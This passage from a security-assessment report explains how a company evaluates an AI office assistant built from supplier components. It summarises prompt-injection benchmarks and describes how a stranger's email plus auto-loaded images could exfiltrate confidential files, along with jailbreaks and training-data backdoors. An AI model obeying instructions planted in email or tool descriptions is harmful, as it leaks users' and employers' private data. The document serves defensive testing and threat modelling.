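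The fields for a model describe the model itself, not what an application lets it do. The company should keep a second list with the current system prompt, each tool the model can call, the account the tool runs under and the data that account can reach. For a hosted model, it should add the host and any company behind the host. The list should also include passwords, keys, databases and network equipment, which *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) counts among the assets of a machine-learning system.

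### Data flows and asset-centric threat modelling

In the office assistant, a stranger's email goes from the mail server into a search index and from there into a prompt. The model's answer then appears in an employee's browser. The company draws this route and notes who can write to the data and who can read it at each point. It also marks each security boundary, such as the one between outsiders and staff, and names the code that enforces it. If only a sentence in the system prompt keeps ordinary employees out of the salary files, no code enforces that boundary, and the company has found a flaw before running any tests.

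Asset-centric threat modelling helps turn the drawing into a list of possible attacks. Many methods start from a known attack and work out how someone could use it on the product, so each new attack means examining the product again. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start from the assets, the things that need protection. They identify eight types in AI systems:

- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
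- datasets
- model parameters
- hyperparameters, such as training settings
- criteria for validating or monitoring the model
- results of that validation or monitoring

For each asset, the analyst records what an attacker could do to it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish nine capabilities. Four are degrees of reading: seeing all of an asset, seeing part of it, inferring its contents from its effects, and observing only when the system uses it. Four are degrees of writing: changing anything, making limited changes, influencing the asset indirectly, and contributing, which means adding data without being able to read what is already there. The ninth is preventing others from using the asset. Contributing matters most for prompt injection, because a stranger who emails the assistant can attack it by adding text to its prompt, even without being able to read or replace the prompt.

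The analyst then describes each known attack by the weakest capabilities it requires. To use a backdoor, for example, an attacker must contribute to the training data and later make limited changes to the model's inputs to insert the trigger. To steal documents through the office assistant, an attacker must contribute to the prompt and read part of the model's output. An email provides the first capability, and a chat window that loads images from outside addresses can provide the second. An analyst who examined only the chat window might find little wrong with it.

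When researchers publish a new attack, the company can compare what the attack requires with the attacker capabilities it has already recorded. For components it can't inspect, the company writes down what an attacker might have done to them before they arrived, and its reasons for thinking so. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept a supplier's reputation as a reason for more trust. Reputation is weak evidence by itself, because a respected laboratory can train on poisoned data without knowing it. Writing the assumption down still helps, because someone can check it later.

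### Reusing suppliers' evidence

Makers of smart cards have long had to assess products built from other companies' parts. A bank card contains a chip from one company and often an application from another, and retesting the chip for every application would waste effort. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, allows composite evaluation, in which a card's evaluators reuse the results of the chip's evaluation. The chip is the base component and the application is the dependent component. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025) states that the method can in principle apply to any secure IT product that contains an independently evaluated component.

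The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) sets out who receives which evidence. The application's developer gets the chip's security target (a statement of the protection its maker claims for it), its user guidance and its certification report. The evaluators of the finished card also get a technical report on the chip's evaluation. The application's developer doesn't see that report, which may contain the chip maker's trade secrets.

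The evaluators rely on this evidence for the chip. They then check that the application's design complies with the chip's guidance, that the delivery procedures are compatible and that the parts fit together. They also test the finished card's functions and search it for vulnerabilities.

The method assumes that the chip's assurance level is at least as high as the one sought for the card. The technical report can be reused for at most 18 months, and if a product has several layers of evaluated components, the oldest report sets the limit. The certification body can demand a new assessment of the chip sooner if attack methods have changed substantially.

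Few AI components come with comparable evidence, but a company can apply the same rules to whatever evidence it has. The rule on assurance levels is the hardest for a model to meet. If the company promises that its office assistant will never show employees files they aren't allowed to open, every component it relies on for that promise must be dependable enough to keep it, and a model that usually follows instructions isn't. The company should check the employee's permissions in code before a file reaches the model, so that the promise no longer depends on the model.

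An 18-month limit on the validity of test results would be much too long for a hosted model that its supplier can replace overnight. Results for such a model should expire when the model changes.

A company that reuses a supplier's evidence must also carry over the supplier's assumptions. Ray's developers, for example, assumed a strictly controlled network, and MCP's makers warned that STDIO is not a sandbox. The company should copy each such condition into its own requirements and make someone responsible for checking it.

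### Testing the parts and then the whole

The company uses the supplier's VEX statement and a reachability check to decide whether a known flaw in a library affects its product. It tests a model by repeatedly attacking the exact version in use. On a hosting platform, it can test its own settings but has to ask the provider about the rest.

A product can fail even if every component passes. Suppose the assistant's search tool returns any document that its own account can read, and the chat window shows each answer only to the employee who asked. If the tool's account can read everything, any employee can read the salary files. Neither component has a bug, but the developers of each assumed that the other would check the employee's permissions.

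*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing output that passed every health check but was wrong. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Most were reliability problems rather than attacks, and 97 of the reports came from a dozen open-source projects, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But an attacker can exploit the same weakness, because a check on one component doesn't show whether another is using its output safely.

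The company therefore has to test the assembled product with complete attacks. For the office assistant, a tester plants a unique secret in a confidential document, sends hostile emails from outside and checks whether the secret arrives at an address the tester controls. The tester should also run ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass the security test.

### Separating the model from the application

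To find out how much a model contributes to a flaw, a tester can swap the model and leave the application alone, then restore the original model and change the application. Each comparison needs the same attacks, the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. Suppose the company tries 200 hostile emails in each of four arrangements and counts how often the secret gets out:

| | Document search always on | Document search off while outside mail is in the prompt |
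|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 (12%) | 0 |
| Model B | 4 (2%) | 0 |

These invented figures show why there may be no single answer. Switching to model B prevents most of the thefts while document search is always on, but makes no difference once the company restricts the search. A tester who tried only the restricted version might conclude that the models were equally resistant. The tester should also count how often each model obeyed the email, even when nothing leaked, because someone may later lift the restriction.

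*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) isolates the model from the rest of the agent by using threat snapshots. Each snapshot reproduces everything a model receives at one moment in an agent's work, and specifies where to insert the attack and how to score the model's response from 0 to 1. This lets researchers test a single call to the model without running the agent.

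The researchers designed ten agents, each with three levels of defence. The first level had a system prompt with minimal security instructions. The second had a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless data around the attack. The third added a judge to the first level, using the same model to check for attacks. In a game, 947 people produced 194,331 different attacks on these agents, and 10,935 succeeded. They selected 210 of the strongest attacks and ran each one five times at every level of the relevant agent, for 3,150 scored attempts per model.

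Of the 34 models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure overall and at every level of defence. Among models that came in several sizes, the larger ones were not noticeably more secure when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning made most models more secure but the smallest ones less secure. Newer models have since replaced many of these, so the study's design is now more useful than its ranking.

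The benchmark doesn't separate the layers completely. At the third level, changing the model also changes the judge. Suppliers of closed models often add their own filters, so the comparison with open-weight models partly measures those filters. Bazinska and colleagues also point out that their method can't measure how likely a hostile document is to reach the model.

Other experiments kept more of the surrounding software. Shaikh and Montaruli connected their 18 models to tools through 11 agent frameworks and, as a baseline, through a direct connection to a programming interface. They ran 45 attacks hidden in tool descriptions and other parts of MCP. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two agent programs, OpenClaw and Nanobot. *SecureGARD* (2026) tested a defence that applies explicit rules to an agent's use of tools, and varied only the model. *Securing AI Agents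 Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) added defences to an application in stages and averaged the results across models.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models | 12 frameworks, including the baseline | 0.4% to 49.7% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 12 frameworks, including the baseline | 18 models | 4.6% to 34.4% |
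| *ClawSafety* | Two agent programs | One model | 40.0% and 48.6% |
| *SecureGARD* | Five models | The application's defence | 0% with every model |
| *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* | The application's defences | The group of models | 73.2% with none, 8.7% with all |

The choice of model affects security a great deal when the surrounding software has no deliberate defence, but much less when the defence is good. With *SecureGARD*, the models differed mainly in usefulness, completing between 23.4% and 61.4% of legitimate tasks when not under attack. Its 0% attack success rate applies to a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who studied the defence might do better.

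In Shaikh and Montaruli's framework comparison, nine of the 12 rows had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, because no framework checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI and AG2 had the two lowest rates, but only by accident. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks before they reached the model, and AG2 rarely completes the outgoing call that an attack needs.

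These averages hide large differences between combinations. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks. In *ClawSafety*, Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable to instructions in skill files (which tell an agent how to do a task) when it ran in OpenClaw, but to email when it ran in Nanobot. A company therefore has to test its own combination of model and software rather than adding up published scores.

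Resistance to one attack also does not guarantee resistance to another. Bazinska and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more secure. But *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) found that, with the framework held fixed, the more capable models were more susceptible to attacks that plant instructions in a coding agent's rule files.

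Studies also define success differently. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 successful attacks but verified a stolen secret in only 255. In most of the others, the model made the call the attacker wanted, but often to a test tool that recorded the call without sending anything. Their rates are therefore better evidence of how often models follow an attacker's instructions than of how often data leaks.

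### Five findings in the office assistant

Suppose the company runs the office assistant in a container on a cloud provider's shared GPU machines. It uses PyTorch 2.5.1, and an administrator loads a laboratory's open weights from a pickle file with weights_only on. The model can search any document the current employee may read, read that employee's mail and send mail for them. The assessment produces five findings:

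| Finding | Where the defect is | Is the assistant affected? | Severity there | Who repairs it | What the company does now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted model file can run code (CVE-2025-32434) | PyTorch | Yes, if an attacker can replace the laboratory's file | Medium | PyTorch's developers have fixed it; the company installs the fix | Updates to 2.6.0 and verifies the file before loading it |
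| Another customer can escape from a container (CVE-2025-23266) | NVIDIA's toolkit on the provider's machine | Only the provider can tell | Critical if the machine was vulnerable and shared | NVIDIA has fixed it; the provider installs the fix | Asks which versions ran and when, and moves confidential work to an unshared machine |
| The model obeys instructions in a stranger's email | The model, and the permissions the application gives it | Yes | Critical | The laboratory can reduce it; the company limits the permissions | Turns off document search while outside mail is in the prompt and has staff approve outgoing mail |
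| The chat window loads outside links automatically | The application | Yes | Low alone, critical with the email flaw | The company | Blocks images and other content from outside addresses |
| An employee jailbreaks the model in their own session | The model's safety training | Yes, but nobody else's data is at risk | Not a security vulnerability | The laboratory, if it chooses | Confirms that permission checks still work and reports the prompt to the laboratory |

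The loader flaw is rated medium because an attacker would first have to tamper with the file on its way to the server. If the company later let employees upload models, the same flaw would become critical, because an attacker could then use any employee's account to take over the server.

Testing the assistant cannot show whether the container escape affected it. Composite evaluation allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. The company should give that verdict here and set a deadline for the provider's answer. If the machine was vulnerable, the company should also replace the assistant's credentials.

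The email and link findings need to be tested together. If the company makes staff approve outgoing mail and then closes the email finding, a secret can still leave in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. If the company blocks images but lets the model send mail freely, the secret can leave by email. Turning off document search while outside mail is in the prompt protects the documents from both routes, but it doesn't protect other private mail already in the prompt, so the company also needs to restrict both routes.

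The company would also have good reason to switch to a model that obeyed hostile emails much less often, but it should keep the restrictions because even an occasional successful attack could expose confidential files.

The jailbreak is different because the employee gains only text. But the company should check whether the jailbroken model can use the search tool to retrieve a file the employee isn't allowed to open. If it can, the application has a vulnerability, because it was relying on the model to protect other people's data. Otherwise, the finding is still only about the content the model produces.

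### Recording who owns each finding

For each finding, the company records the affected version, a test that reproduces the problem, its severity and the reasons for that rating. It also names the organisation that will fix the problem and the employee who will protect users until then. The company should not assume that a supplier will accept responsibility.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP SDK replied that the host application should review tool calls. LangChain's maintainers said their library was not the place for validation. Microsoft, which makes the AutoGen framework, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, treated MCP servers as something users had chosen to trust. That position is reasonable when a company runs its own servers, but less so when it installs one from a public registry. A company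 that listed the framework as the owner and waited for a fix would have remained exposed.

A company that checks tool descriptions itself would still need to limit what the tools can do, because checking offers only partial protection. The researchers' scanner rejected 20 of 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

### Repeating the assessment after a change

The company doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment after every change:

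| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new library version | The check for inherited flaws and the product tests that use the library |
| A new model, adapted weights or system prompt | The hostile-prompt tests, the ordinary tasks and the complete attacks |
| A new tool or permission | The data-flow drawing, the list of attackers' capabilities, the severity ratings and the complete attacks |
| A new host | The questions to the provider and the tests of settings and access |
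| A newly published attack | The comparison with attackers' capabilities, then a test if the attack looks possible |

In composite evaluation, when a base component changes, the body that certified it assesses the change first. The finished product's certification body then uses that assessment to examine the product. An AI company can ask its supplier what changed, but it still has to run its own tests, because the supplier doesn't know which prompts and permissions the product uses.

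Suppliers don't always announce changes, so the company should also run a small, fixed set of tests every day. If a hosted model suddenly refuses more requests or obeys a larger share of hostile ones, its supplier may have replaced it. Stable results don't prove that nothing changed, since the tests cover only a few behaviours.

The same precaution works for components the company runs itself. In one incident that Paul and Nandy describe, a scheduled job switched the model that indexed a company's documents but not the matching one that processed users' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, yet the system kept giving fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. A daily check of that average could have revealed the problem on the first day.
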